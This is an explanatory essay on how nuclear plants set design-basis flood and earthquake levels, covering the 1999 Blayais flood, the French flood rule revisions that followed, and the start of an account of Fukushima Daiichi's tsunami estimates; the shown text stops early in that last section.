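# Revising nuclear design-basis hazards after the Blayais flood and Fukushima

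## What a design basis is and why some events fall outside it

The design basis of a nuclear power plant is the set of events and hazard levels that the operator must show the plant can withstand using its safety systems. A typical set includes a large pipe break, the loss of grid power, an earthquake of a stated strength and a flood up to a stated height. A beyond-design-basis event is one that is more severe than these or of a kind that the set leaves out. The idea dates from the early 1960s, when the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American reactors, began to require safety systems that could cope with a prescribed list of breakdowns and accidents.

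Two later floods were outside the design basis of the plants they hit. On 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dyke of the Blayais plant in south-west France. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Afterwards, regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan rewrote their requirements. It is less clear whether the new requirements prepared plants for unforeseen events in general or mainly for another large flood.

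### What a reactor needs after shutdown

Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat. Operators cannot stop the decay, so water has to carry the heat away for a long time after shutdown. Otherwise, the fuel overheats and breaks down, releasing radioactive material and, in water-cooled reactors, hydrogen that can explode.

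The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which date from 1971 and still apply in the United States as part of the Code of Federal Regulations, require a plant to have a system that removes decay heat from the core. The plant must be able to transfer its heat to an ultimate heat sink, which is the river, sea or air that finally receives it. It must also have electricity for its safety equipment, both from the grid and from sources on site, and a containment around the reactor that forms an essentially leak-tight barrier against releases. Most of the pumps run on electricity, and without them the heat does not reach the heat sink. Heat that stays inside raises the pressure in the containment, so if a plant loses power for long enough, the containment may fail too.

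Designers guard against breakdowns by duplicating equipment, so that the plant copes with the failure of any one component. Suppose that each of two diesel generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If nothing links the failures, both fail together one time in ten thousand, and a third generator brings that down to one in a million. But if all three are in the same basement, a flood that fills it disables every one of them, and adding a fourth there would not help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. External hazards such as floods and earthquakes readily cause such failures because they act on the whole site at once.

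*The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes this pattern at Fukushima Daiichi. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the diesel generators started as they should. About 40 minutes later the tsunami arrived, and five of the six reactors lost all alternating current. Losing both the outside grid and the plant's emergency alternating-current supply is called a station blackout. One air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor survived, and the operators used it to keep two reactors safe. French engineers had drawn a similar lesson from the Blayais flood. *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) warned that one flood could cut off both the outside power and the heat sink from several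 reactors at once, while blocked roads kept help away.

The US criteria addressed part of the problem by counting several failures with one cause as a single failure. But for core cooling they required designers to consider two cases, loss of the grid with the on-site supply working and loss of the on-site supply with the grid working. Neither covers a station blackout, in which both are lost. The criteria also required two physically independent lines from the grid but allowed both to run through one switchyard. The text in force in August 2026 still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in the systems that shut the reactor down among the matters awaiting further work.

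### How engineers choose the level

US law defines design bases in terms of the functions that equipment must perform and the values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds for design", according to *Definitions* in the eCFR, the online federal code. Most floods have no natural upper limit, so somebody has to choose the value, and there are two main ways to do it.

One way to set a design-basis flood is statistical. Engineers collect measurements of river flow or sea level near the site, keep the values above some high threshold, fit a curve to them and extend the curve to an event rarer than any in the record. They express its rarity as a return period, the average time between events of at least that size. A 1,000-year flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any given year. Two can occur in the same decade, and a flood last year does not reduce the chance of another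 this year.

The other way to set a design basis is to postulate an event without estimating its probability. Reactor designers do this when they assume that the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks completely. For river sites in France, engineers assume that each large dam upstream collapses in turn, for whatever reason, and calculate which collapse would bring the highest water to the plant. They assume that concrete dams fail instantly and earth dams fail gradually. This method avoids relying on a probability that nobody could estimate with confidence, but it covers only the events that somebody thought to postulate.

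The American criteria of 1971 for natural hazards start from the worst event on record for the site and its surroundings, and require a margin to allow for how short and inaccurate that record is. For earthquakes, the design level is the safe shutdown earthquake, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as the ground motion under which certain structures and equipment must keep working.

Since the 1970s, analysts have also been able to use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often chains of failures would lead to core damage or a radioactive release. The NRC published the first such assessment for nuclear plants in 1975. It ranked accidents by frequency and consequence, whether or not they belonged to the design basis, so this method can identify dangerous sequences that the design basis omits. For floods and earthquakes, however, it relies on the same hazard curves,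 and any errors in those curves carry over into its results.

### What a 1,000-year level promises

The chance of seeing a 1,000-year flood depends on how long plants run and how many there are. If T is the return period in years, the chance of no exceedance in one year is 1 − 1/T, so the chance of at least one in n years at a single site is 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. For several sites with independent floods, the exponent becomes the number of years multiplied by the number of sites. France has 19 nuclear sites, and 40 years is a reasonable working life for a plant, which gives 760 site-years.

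| Return period of the chosen level | Chance of exceedance, one site, 40 years | Chance of at least one exceedance, 19 independent sites, 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.4% | 7% |
| 1,000 years | 3.9% | 53% |
| 300 years | 12.5% | 92% |

The odds that water will pass the chosen level are about 1 in 25 at a single plant. Across all 19 plants a regulator oversees, it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once. This would not necessarily cause an accident, since a sealed door may stop the water. Regulators also add margins. According to Vial and Rebour, a margin in the French rule for river sites makes an exceedance about ten times rarer, so the top row is closer to what the rule's drafters intended.

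The figures for 19 sites assume that the sites are independent, which is doubtful. In December 2003 a single flood on the Rhône carried debris towards the water intakes of the plants along the river, and the Japanese earthquake of 2011 shut down 11 reactors at four sites. Such links lower the chance that the level is exceeded at any site. In the extreme case, where one flood passes the level at all 19 sites or at none, that chance falls from 53% to 3.9%, but any exceedance affects all 19 plants on the same day. The average number of sites where the level is exceeded is about 0.75 either way. A country with one stock of spare pumps and one team of specialists could probably handle floods at scattered sites, but would struggle if every site flooded at once.

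The return period itself is also doubtful, and this seems the more serious weakness. A site with 100 years of good measurements has a less than 10% chance of having recorded even one 1,000-year flood, so the curve usually has to extend beyond the data, where its shape is an assumption. Another curve that fits the same data equally well can give a noticeably different level. Before their flood rule came into force in 1984, French specialists acknowledged that the country's data could not support estimates rarer than 1 in 1,000 a year. As the bottom row of the table shows, if the supposed 1,000-year level is really a 300-year level, the risk at one site over 40 years triples, and an exceedance at one or more of the 19 sites becomes close to certain.

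Hazard estimates also change as knowledge grows. When Miller and colleagues reviewed the American plants in 2011, newer data and models showed a higher earthquake hazard at some sites in the central and eastern United States than their designers had assumed.

### How much a small excess matters

A modest error in the design-basis level is tolerable if damage grows slowly above it, as it often does in earthquakes. Miller and colleagues noted that equipment qualified for the safe shutdown earthquake is unlikely to fail until the shaking is about twice as strong, and that shaking of that strength is typically five to ten times less frequent. Flood damage can increase more abruptly, because water a few centimetres above a doorway sill can reach the switchgear, while water a centimetre below it does no harm. A point at which a slightly worse hazard causes a much worse outcome is called a cliff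 edge.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) design standard, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), requires designers to keep "an adequate margin" above the hazard levels for the site and to avoid cliff edges. Course slides from Tokai University (2024) reproduce the paragraph, which gives no figure for this margin. For the items that ultimately prevent a large or early release, the margin must also cover hazards more severe than the design basis, according to slides from Tokai University (2025).

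Any safety margin can be exceeded, and the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi exceeded the site's protection by about 8 metres. The older answer to this problem is defence in depth, which uses successive independent layers of protection, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. For flooding, the layers are roughly keeping the water out, cooling the fuel if water gets in, and protecting people nearby if the fuel is damaged. This works only if the layers are independent, and a common cause can disable several at once.

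### Five questions for any revision

After a flood exceeds the design basis, a regulator can respond in two ways. A hazard-specific revision raises protection against one named hazard, for example with a higher flood wall. Cause-independent protection is the ability to restore a lost safety function whatever caused the loss, for example with a portable pump and generator that can cool the core after a flood, a fire or an event nobody had considered. A flood wall works without anybody having to act, and engineers can check it against a specified water level. Portable equipment needs trained people, time and a clear road, but it does not depend on having predicted the event correctly.

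In practice, protection that seems independent of an accident's cause may be only partly so. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US plants acquired equipment and procedures for cooling fuel without the site's normal power distribution. The guidance called for storing the equipment more than 91 metres from whatever a large fire or explosion might destroy. It did not call for protection from floods, earthquakes or high winds, so a flood could have disabled both the installed pumps and the spares. It also called for only enough equipment to serve one reactor at a time.

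1. Did it raise the level for the hazard that struck? This is the least that one would expect. The method matters as well as the new height, because a higher level from the same short record carries the same doubt.

2. Did it add other hazards and combinations? Combinations are easy to underrate. If a 1,000-year river flood and a 100-year gale are unrelated, both occur in a given year with a chance of 1 in 100,000. On a coast, one storm raises the sea and drives the waves, and the pair is then far more likely than the multiplication suggests. After Blayais, French engineers widened their list of flood phenomena from five to 13, though all 13 were still ways for water to reach a plant.

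3. Did it require cause-independent protection? And would that protection survive the event that creates the need for it? Since the 1980s US plants have had to ride out a station blackout for a set time, in practice four to eight hours. The guidance for setting that time took account of high winds and snow as causes of a lost grid, and left out earthquakes and floods. Nor did plants have to consider whether the event that cut the grid had also wrecked the diesel generators.

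4. Did it cover deliberate attack? A return period means little here. An attacker picks the moment and can aim at the main system and its backup together, so the record of past attacks is a poor guide to the next one.

5. Did it create a standing duty to revise? A plant can run for decades on what its designers knew when they applied for the licence. Changing that takes backfitting, the imposition of new requirements on plants that are already licensed. In the United States the NRC must normally show that the added safety justifies the cost, unless the change is necessary for what the law calls adequate protection, or redefines it. Past American reviews of old plants were separate programmes with an end date, part of a set of requirements that grew piece by piece. Miller and colleagues wanted operators to confirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years, and to upgrade the plant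 where the answer had changed.

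## The 1999 Blayais flood and the French flood rules that followed

In 1999, French nuclear plants followed a flood rule called *Règle fondamentale de sûreté* ("basic safety rule") I.2.e, or RFS I.2.e, which had been in force since 12 April 1984. It set out how to calculate a site's design-basis water level and how to keep water at that level away from the safety equipment. The Blayais flood showed that the calculation left out waves and that many openings in the plant's buildings were not watertight.

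### The rule of 1984

The rule relied mainly on two protections. The platform, the levelled ground under the buildings with safety equipment, had to be at least as high as the design-basis water level. Operators also had to close every opening through which water could reach safety equipment below platform level. Some plants built before the rule had platforms that were too low. Their operators still had to close the openings and propose further measures that gave equal protection.

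The formula for the water level had three versions, depending on the type of site. Vial and Rebour describe them, and the 2011 *Complementary safety assessments* by ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, gives the tide used in each. French tide tables grade each tide by a coefficient, and the rule used 120 for the highest tide that the sun and moon can produce and 70 for an average one.

| Site | Design-basis water level under RFS I.2.e |
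|---|---|
| River | The higher of: (a) the 1,000-year river flow plus 15%; (b) the failure of the most dangerous upstream dam during a 100-year flow, or during the largest flood on record if that was greater |
| Coast | The highest tide (120) plus the 1,000-year storm surge |
| Estuary | The highest of: (a) the highest tide plus the 1,000-year storm surge; (b) the dam failure as for a river site, plus an average tide (70); (c) the 1,000-year river flood plus the highest tide |

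Engineers set the design flow for a 1,000-year river flood by taking the top of the estimate's 70% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value about seven times in ten, and adding 15%. If the best estimate were 8,000 cubic metres a second and the top of the interval 9,000, the design flow would be 10,350. The interval allows for the shortness of the flow record, but not for the possibility that engineers fitted the wrong curve to it.

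On the coast, engineers subtracted the predicted tide from the measured sea level to get the surge. They extrapolated the surges to a 1,000-year value, about 2 metres for French coastal plants, and added it to the highest tide. This is cautious, because a storm that rare would have to coincide with the peak of one of the highest tides to produce such a level.

The rule dealt with tsunamis through the same definition of surge. Storms cause most abnormally high sea levels, but a gauge records them whatever their cause, so the drafters reasoned that the extreme surge also covered tsunamis. Some evidence supported this. Apart from fluctuations of a few centimetres caused by very distant tsunamis, nobody had recorded one on the French Atlantic coast. The best-documented tsunami nearby, from the 1755 Lisbon earthquake, raised the water by about 2 metres in several harbours in southern England and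 Ireland, roughly as much as the 1,000-year surge.

The assumption looks reasonable for estimating height on that coast, but it is weak as a general method because a curve fitted to a few decades of storms contains no information about how often distant earthquakes happen. It also treats two events as equivalent even though they give very different amounts of warning, which mattered once French plants relied on weather forecasts to prepare for floods.

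All the formulas gave the level of still water, and none of them included waves.

### The night of 27 December 1999

The Blayais plant has four 900-megawatt pressurised-water reactors on marshy ground beside the Gironde estuary, 50 kilometres north-west of Bordeaux. It belongs to EDF, which runs all of France's nuclear power plants. The sea affects the water level there more than the river does, so engineers used the coastal formula, which gave a level of 5.02 metres above the French national datum, according to *Rapport sur l'inondation du site du Blayais*, completed in January 2000 by IPSN, the institute that advised the regulator.

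The platform stood at 4.5 metres, about half a metre below the design-basis flood level, so the plant depended on a dyke. The dyke was 5.2 metres high along the estuary but only 4.75 metres high on the other sides, which was also below the design-basis level. The records gave no cause for alarm, because a gauge at Pauillac, 2.5 kilometres upstream, had never measured more than 4.12 metres, a level reached in March 1979.

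EDF already knew that the dyke was too low. Based on its own studies, it had raised the design-basis level to 5.46 metres in the 1998 edition of the plant's safety report, and it planned to raise the dyke to 5.70 metres. It first scheduled the work for 2000, then postponed it to 2002. On 29 November 1999, four weeks before the storm, the regional inspectorate wrote to EDF asking for an explanation.

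The storm brought winds of 180 to 200 kilometres an hour. Reactors 1, 2 and 4 were at full power, and reactor 3 was shut down after refuelling. At about 19:30 all four units lost their auxiliary supply from the 225-kilovolt grid. Reactors 2 and 4 also lost the main 400-kilovolt grid, failed to switch over to supplying themselves, and shut down automatically. Their diesel generators started and ran until the main grid returned at about 22:20. Reactors 1 and 3 never lost their 400-kilovolt line.

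Meanwhile, the wind was driving waves up the estuary. The tide that evening was ordinary, with a coefficient of 77, but the storm had already raised the water level. The waves, which Vial and Rebour put at 1.5 to 2 metres high, washed over the dyke, mainly on its northern side. They also shifted the dyke's rock armour and levelled the top of the dyke on the estuary side. More water came in from the flooded marshes along an access road at the north-west corner. IPSN, using information from the operator, put the start of the flooding at about 19:30, two hours before high tide, whereas Vial and Rebour put it at about 21:30. Staff later used branches caught in the gates to estimate the depth of water on the site, which was about 30 centimetres at the north-west corner.

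Thirty centimetres of water did so much damage because the trenches for cables and steam pipes under the platform were covered with metal plates and concrete panels that were not watertight. Water poured through the gaps and lifting holes into a general gallery that almost encircles the buildings, at a rate that IPSN estimated at 20,000 to 40,000 cubic metres an hour. From there it burst open a fire door and entered the electrical building of unit 1, then flowed into the connected electrical building of unit 2. It also reached the basements of the fuel buildings through holes around pipes. By 1 January EDF had pumped out about 90,000 cubic metres.

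The flood caused a common-cause failure among the pumps. The fuel-building basements of units 1 and 2 held the pumps that inject water into the reactor if a pipe breaks and the pumps that spray water into the containment to cool it. Each reactor had two of each kind, and EDF declared all eight unavailable. At unit 1, water also drowned the motors of two of the four pumps in the essential service water system, which carries heat from the reactor's equipment to the estuary. The other two, on a separate train, kept working, and any one pump could supply the whole flow. Water also disabled some electrical switchboards. Units 3 and 4 had a different layout of trenches and galleries, and very little water got in.

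No pipe broke, so the plant did not need its injection and spray pumps that night. The steam generators removed the reactors' decay heat, and a separate emergency system with three pumps kept them supplied with water. One pump was enough, and none showed any sign of failure. IPSN calculated on the morning of 28 December that if this system had failed at unit 1, the operators would have had more than ten hours to act before the core melted. Vial, Rebour and colleagues (2002), in *Generic results and conclusions of re-evaluating the flooding protection*, judged that the event had not endangered the local population. French regulators rated it at level 2 on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale.

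The emergency response worked less well than the equipment. At about 22:00 an alarm for high water in the estuary reached the control room of unit 4. The operators apparently thought that the procedure they were already following, for loss of the grid, covered it, and they did not pass the alarm on to the other three units, although the instructions required it. If they had, unit 1 would have shut down earlier and had less decay heat to remove. The control-room instruction for high water also did not tell operators to activate the site's emergency plan, although the plan listed high water as a trigger. Floodwater and fallen trees blocked the roads until about 02:00. The plant called in its emergency teams at 03:00, and the emergency plan came into effect at 09:00, at the regulator's request.

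### Would a higher dyke have been enough?

The Pauillac gauge read 4.46 metres, well below the design-basis level of 5.02 metres, before it and every other gauge on the estuary failed. The true peak may have been higher. IPSN found signs that water had crossed obstacles between 5 and 5.30 metres high, but waves can account for much of the difference between those heights and the gauge reading. IRSN (2013), the institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety into which IPSN had merged, also attributed the failure of the dykes to waves that the storm raised in the estuary. It is therefore quite possible that the Blayais flood never exceeded the design-basis level as RFS I.2.e defined it. The flood was outside the design basis mainly because the formula did not cover floods of its kind.

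The crest of a wave stands roughly half the wave's height above the surrounding water, so waves of 1.5 to 2 metres on water at 4.46 metres would reach about 5.2 to 5.5 metres, which is over the old dyke but under the planned one. On this estimate, the dyke that EDF had postponed would have kept out much of the water that night, which is some evidence for doing hazard-specific work on time. The estimate is rough because waves run higher up a sloping bank than they reach in open water. If the same storm had come on a tide of coefficient 120, the water would have been considerably higher, and a 5.70-metre dyke would probably not have been enough.

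On 7 January the regulator authorised EDF to move reactors 1 and 2 to a refuelling shutdown so that workers could repair the flooded systems, but it excluded the period of spring tides that would begin on 21 January and peak at coefficient 105. IPSN wanted a reliable alarm, a repaired dyke and sealed openings before then. It also warned that the hasty measures to protect reactors 1 and 2 might make reactors 3 and 4 more vulnerable, through routes that nobody had yet identified.

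### From five phenomena to 21 hazards

IPSN's first check of the 19 French sites, in January 2000, showed that Blayais was not an isolated case. Only Chooz, Civaux and Cattenom met both requirements of the 1984 rule with wide margins. Eight sites had platforms above the design-basis level but needed closer checks of their openings. Six, including Blayais, Gravelines and Chinon, had platforms below that level, which the rule allowed if other measures compensated. The platforms at Fessenheim and Tricastin were lower than the water in the adjacent canals.

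The full reassessment began in March 2000 and brought together EDF, the regulator and its technical advisers. The engineers first listed every phenomenon that could cause a flood, without regard to how likely it was in France. They then removed those that geography ruled out and those that another phenomenon covered. An ice jam on a river, for example, counted as part of river flooding. Thirteen phenomena remained. Five came from the 1984 rule, namely river floods, dam failure, tides, storm surges and tsunamis, and eight were new:

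- waves on the sea
- waves on a river or channel, which would include the Gironde
- the swell that forms when valves close or pumps stop suddenly
- the failure of a canal bank, basin or tank that holds water above the platform
- the failure of a pipe or other part of a cooling circuit
- short, intense rain on the site
- long, steady rain on the site
- rising groundwater

For each scenario, the engineers described how severe the event would be, how fast it would develop, how long it would last and, where they could calculate it, how often it would occur. The speed mattered because it determined how much warning a plant would have. Several scenarios did not involve weather. For a cooling-circuit failure, they assumed a partial break beside one of the large circulating-water pumps, like the one at the Spanish plant of Vandellòs. About 20 cubic metres of water would escape every second until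 somebody closed it off by hand within 20 minutes. The total would be about 24,000 cubic metres, roughly a quarter of what EDF pumped out at Blayais.

The engineers derived 21 hazards from the 13 phenomena. Six were the levels in the 1984 rule. Eight combined one of those levels, or a milder version of it, with waves, rain or swell. Three were single events (a failed water store, a failed circuit and an intense downpour), and four were the rises in groundwater that the other hazards would cause.

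The engineers used expert judgement to choose the combinations, mainly by considering whether the events depended on each other, and did not calculate a probability for any pair. For example, Vial and Rebour explain that a river flood comes from run-off and has no direct link with a strong wind at the plant. For river sites, the engineers therefore combined 100-year waves with the 1,000-year flood but left out the extra 15% of flow. At the coast, where flooding and waves share a cause, they added the 100-year waves to the full design-basis level, which includes the highest tide and the 1,000-year surge.

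Rain on the site is linked to river flooding in a different way, through the operation of the plant. Rainwater normally drains into the river by gravity, but in a high flood the operators have to close the drains to keep the river from coming up through them, and any rain that then falls on the site stays there. The engineers therefore combined a 100-year rainfall with a 100-year river flood, and a 10-year rainfall with the full design-basis river flood. They added no rain to a dam failure, which they considered improbable enough already.

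The choice of 100-year waves for the coast is open to doubt, because a storm that causes a 1,000-year surge may well also cause waves rarer than once in a century. Assuming the highest tide partly compensates for this, since most storms will miss that tide, as the 1999 storm did. But nobody calculated by how much, so nobody could say how much safer the new design basis was than the old one.

### Sealed buildings and hours of warning

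The reassessment had to determine how high the water would rise and how each hazard would affect a plant. The engineers checked whether a flood could enter the nuclear buildings, cut off cooling water or grid power, or block the roads. Vial and Rebour report how many sites were vulnerable to each.

| Weakness | Sites, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Water on the platform from a river flood, a dam failure, or a tide with surge and waves | 10 |
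| Swell from valves or pumps | 1 |
| Failure of a basin or other water store above the platform | 3 |
| Heavy rain | 5 |
| Flooding of the equipment that filters the cooling water and monitors the filters | 6 |
| Debris that blocks the water intakes of several reactors at once | 19 |
| Loss of the grid through flooding or, on the coast, a storm | 9 |
| Isolation of the site | 8 |

Dykes and walls were meant to keep water off the platform. EDF also created a sealed zone at every plant, known as the watertight area or volumetric protection, around the underground parts of the buildings that hold the equipment for shutting a reactor down and keeping it safe. At some sites the zone extends above ground. Workers had to find and seal every pipe or cable opening, hatch and door, using materials that had passed qualification tests. They also had to look for ways water could bypass the barrier, such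 as through the pipes that drain the rooms inside it. Maintenance sometimes requires an open hatch, so plants had to be able to close hatches quickly after a warning.

Because a sealed area may still leak, the engineers checked that the sump pumps inside it could remove the leakage. They also provided mobile pumps, with an emergency power supply, for staff to install during the warning period, and added detectors to alert the control room if water was getting in. The pumps add a layer of defence in depth behind the seal, but they can remove only a limited flow and would not keep up if a door in the seal burst, as the fire door did in 1999.

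Much of the plan depends on having enough time, so EDF defined up to four warning phases for each site and set the threshold for each phase so that staff could finish their preparations before any harm to the plant.

1. In the stand-by phase, staff follow the forecasts.
2. In the vigilance phase, they take some early actions.
3. In the early-warning phase, they protect the site and fill its tanks, including the fuel tanks of the diesel generators. A team on site takes charge of this work, and brings in extra staff in case the roads close.
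4. In the alert phase, they bring the reactors to a safe shutdown, and EDF and the authorities activate the national emergency teams.

The warning signals differ by site. Operators at Blayais follow forecasts of wind speed and water level, while those at Bugey follow the flow of the Rhône, as ASN noted. The weather service, Météo France, provides the forecasts under a national agreement. Every site has a warning system except two on the coast that the engineers did not consider sensitive to flooding.

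This arrangement suits storms and most river floods, which forecasters can predict. It suits tsunamis much less well, because waves from a nearby earthquake could arrive before staff had closed the hatches. The 21 hazards did not include tsunamis separately, and the 1984 assumption that surge covered them remained in place. In effect, surge was now assumed to cover the time available to respond to a tsunami as well as the height of the water, with less evidence for the assumption about time. ASN told EDF to study protections that need no human action.

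Before 1999, French accident procedures generally assumed trouble at one reactor, with the rest of the site able to help. The revised procedures covered simultaneous accidents at every unit, and a flood that cut off both the cooling water and the grid. ASN later explained that an isolated site could not receive relief for its shift crews, fuel for its diesel generators or mobile equipment. Site-specific procedures now required staff to fill the tanks before the roads closed. EDF wrote national guidelines for organising a site when several units are in an emergency. The off-site emergency plans did not change because the reviewers saw no need to adapt them.

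### What was unfinished in 2011

Expert committees examined the results in March 2007. ASN concluded that the measures were significant progress and should give the plants sufficient protection against floods. Four years later, when it reviewed the plants again after Fukushima, part of the work was still outstanding. ASN listed the main items:

- At Cruas and Tricastin, EDF had not completed the protection around the site against the largest 1,000-year flood and a dam failure.
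- At Saint-Alban, it had not finished similar work.
- At Gravelines, it still had to raise and strengthen the protection against waves.
- At Gravelines and Blayais, the pumps that drain the site had no backup power supply.
- Some sites lacked a device to stop the circulating-water pumps automatically, and some buildings lacked raised door sills.

Twelve years after the flood, Blayais itself had no backup power for pumps it would need in a storm, when the grid is most likely to fail. In January 2000 IPSN had counted Cruas and Saint-Alban among the sites whose platforms stood above the design-basis level. They probably moved onto the list of sites needing work because EDF had since updated that level at every plant and added the new hazards.

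ASN set a deadline of 2014. Its inspectors found that several sites needed to manage their watertight areas better. This work continues after construction, because a sealed wall stays sealed only if somebody replaces the plug after each job that opens it. According to ASN, the analysis also found cliff edges at some plants, where water slightly above the design-basis level would cut off all electrical power.

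The delay had several causes, and only some of them discredit the reassessment. EDF had to study 21 hazards at 19 sites and do construction work in running plants. But it had also postponed the original dyke at Blayais for two years, and it had most of a decade after the flood. The record suggests that a regulator needs to set binding dates as well as identify the right protections. ASN turned to a formal requirement only in 2011.

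### The flood guide of 2013

The regulator had meanwhile decided to replace the 1984 rule. In 2005 it set up a working group of its own staff, IRSN, the operators and specialists in hydrology, hydraulics and meteorology. The group delivered a draft in December 2009. A public consultation in 2010 produced more than 350 proposed changes, and expert committees gave their opinion in May 2012. The regulator approved the text as Guide No. 13 on 8 January 2013, after eight years of work (ASN, 2013), and judged the old rule obsolete.

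The guide applies to laboratories, fuel factories and waste stores on the surface as well as to reactors, both new and existing. It is a recommendation, so an operator may use another method, but should explain why at the plant's next safety review and show that the result is satisfactory. IRSN's *Guide pour la protection des installations nucléaires de base contre les inondations* (2012) sets out the 11 "reference situations" that replace the earlier hazards: local rain, floods from a small catchment, floods from a large catchment, failures of structures or circuits, swell from hydraulic works, rising groundwater, dam failure, waves raised by local wind, sea level, ocean waves and seiches. Neither the 1984 rule nor the list of 13 phenomena had included seiches, which are slow back-and-forth movements of the water in a harbour or bay.

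The largest change was to the target. The 1984 rule had used 1,000-year events with various margins, and its drafters had not quantified how rare the combinations were. For the guide, the working group aimed for about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that water would exceed each reference situation, including the uncertainty of the estimate. Where data were too poor for that, the group made the event more severe or combined it with another. *Un nouveau guide sur la protection des installations nucléaires contre l'inondation* (2014) explains that meeting the target for local rain required a new method.

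One limitation of the target is that it applies to each situation separately. If seven situations were relevant to a site and independent, the chance that at least one would be exceeded in a given year would be about 7 in 10,000. Many of them depend on each other, which lowers the figure, and the target is only an order of magnitude. It still defines the intended protection much more explicitly than the 1984 rule did.

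ASN specified that the reference situations must be at least as severe as any relevant past event. Designers of new plants should allow for foreseeable changes in climate over the plant's whole life. At each safety review, operators of existing plants should allow for the changes foreseeable before the next review. The guide also covers a wider range of consequences, including site isolation and the loss of outside power or outside help. The 11 situations do not include tsunami as a separate entry, although ASN approved the guide almost two years after Fukushima.

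### Estimating extreme sea levels

Tides are predictable, so nearly all the uncertainty about extreme sea levels at a coastal plant comes from the surge. By 1999, gauges on the Gironde had been recording for only a few decades, and every one of them failed during that year's storm. The record therefore has no measured peak for what may be its most informative event, and analysts have to reconstruct one from models or marks on the ground.

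The usual remedies for a short record are to add older floods from archives and to pool measurements from several ports on one coast. A large storm raises the water at many ports at once, so pooling ten ports with 40 years of data each gives 400 years of readings but far less than 400 years' worth of independent storm data.

As seas rise, past water levels understate future ones, however long the record. This has led to further work at Blayais. In October 2019, ASN (2019) issued a decision on the dykes around the plant and cited the 1999 flood as the reason to consider additional situations. An application, the *Formulaire de demande au cas par cas* (2021), describes new protection against an extreme overflow of the Gironde. The new protection would occupy about 12,700 square metres beyond the existing dykes and dry out about 9,460 square metres of wetland.

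By 2025 EDF had calculated a new maximum overflow level for the site that included sea-level rise. In its file for a public inquiry on reactor 1, the *Enquête Publique du réacteur n° 1 de Blayais*, EDF reported that it had raised the roughly 3-kilometre dyke around the site and was still raising a wave wall along 1 kilometre of the estuary. The same safety review included a probabilistic risk assessment of high sea levels and an analysis of climatic hazards rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year. The calculated flood level at Blayais has thus risen at least twice since the 5.02 metres in the old safety report, which gives more confidence in the review process than in any single figure.

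### Shared failures and the limits of a flood review

Besides showing that a dyke was too low, the Blayais flood taught French engineers that a flood could degrade the safety of every reactor on a site. IPSN stated this main lesson within three weeks. The reassessment that followed covered the functions a plant would lose, and its findings, such as the loss of the grid and cooling water at several units together, would be just as useful after an earthquake or a storm without a flood. Of the eight weaknesses it identified, only debris in the intakes affected all 19 sites, and this can happen without water entering the plant.

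The Rhône flood of December 2003 was an early test of that finding, and EDF changed its procedures and some equipment afterwards. Even so, at the beginning of December 2009, plant matter blocked the intake of two of the four reactors at Cruas, on the same river. The reassessment had identified this shared failure, which was outside its main subject, but had not done enough to prevent it. IRSN's *Renforcement de la protection des sites en bordure d'estuaire ou de rivière* describes the Cruas event and Blayais as two notable cases of external hazards. The Cruas event led to another review, of the design of the plants' cooling-water supply, and in 2011 ASN was still pressing EDF to finish it.

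The rest of the evidence suggests that the review stayed mostly within flooding. It covered earthquakes, explosions and aircraft crashes only as events that might break a basin or a tank and release its water. The required equipment keeps water out, removes it or gives staff time to prepare. The mobile pumps were for emptying flooded rooms and had no role in cooling a reactor. Apart from the improved planning for several units, the plants would have been little better prepared than before for a fire that destroyed the same switchboards.

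The decision to limit the review to flooding was defensible. The Blayais flood had just exposed that weakness, six sites had platforms below the design-basis level, and a review of every hazard would have taken longer than the flood review, which was already behind schedule. However, IPSN's report of January 2000 had suggested that the flood might cast doubt on the usual methods for setting other extreme hazards, such as earthquakes and severe cold. The later history of heat protection indicates that this did not lead to a general revision of the same depth. As with flooding, EDF made changes after an event, setting up its programme for very hot weather after the heatwaves of 2003 and 2006 and carrying out most of the work between 2013 and 2017.

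EDF's inquiry file for Blayais 1 includes probabilistic studies of fires, earthquakes, explosions and floods from inside and outside the plant. Fires in the electrical building and earthquakes contributed most to the risk of core damage, which may partly reflect the success of the flood protection. At the plant where the French revisions began, more of the remaining risk therefore comes from hazards that the flood review did not address than from flooding.

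The reassessment considered the loss of the grid and the cooling water, but assumed that the diesel generators inside the watertight area would keep running. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, ASN concluded that plants also needed means to cope with a very long loss of power or cooling water across a whole site, and with natural events more severe than the design basis. It required EDF to build a "hard core" of equipment for such cases.

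## How Fukushima Daiichi came to lie outside its design basis

In the 1960s, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami 3.1 metres above sea level. It later raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1 metres. In the same period, its engineers ran a trial calculation that gave about 15 metres, but neither the company nor the regulator acted on it. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached 14 to 15 metres over much of the site.

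| Date of estimate | Tsunami height | Earthquake assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Original licence | 3.1 m | The Chilean earthquake of 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Known past earthquakes near Japan, with none directly off Fukushima |
| 2007–2009 (trial calculation) | about 15 m | Magnitude 8.3, directly off Fukushima |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | As in 2002, with newer data on the seabed and tides |

### From 3.1 to 6.1 metres

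The original figure was the height that the tsunami from Chile had reached at Onahama, a port in Fukushima Prefecture. The designers had no record of tsunami heights at the site and no evidence of earthquakes directly offshore. According to the IAEA's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, they took this lack of data as support for the low level.

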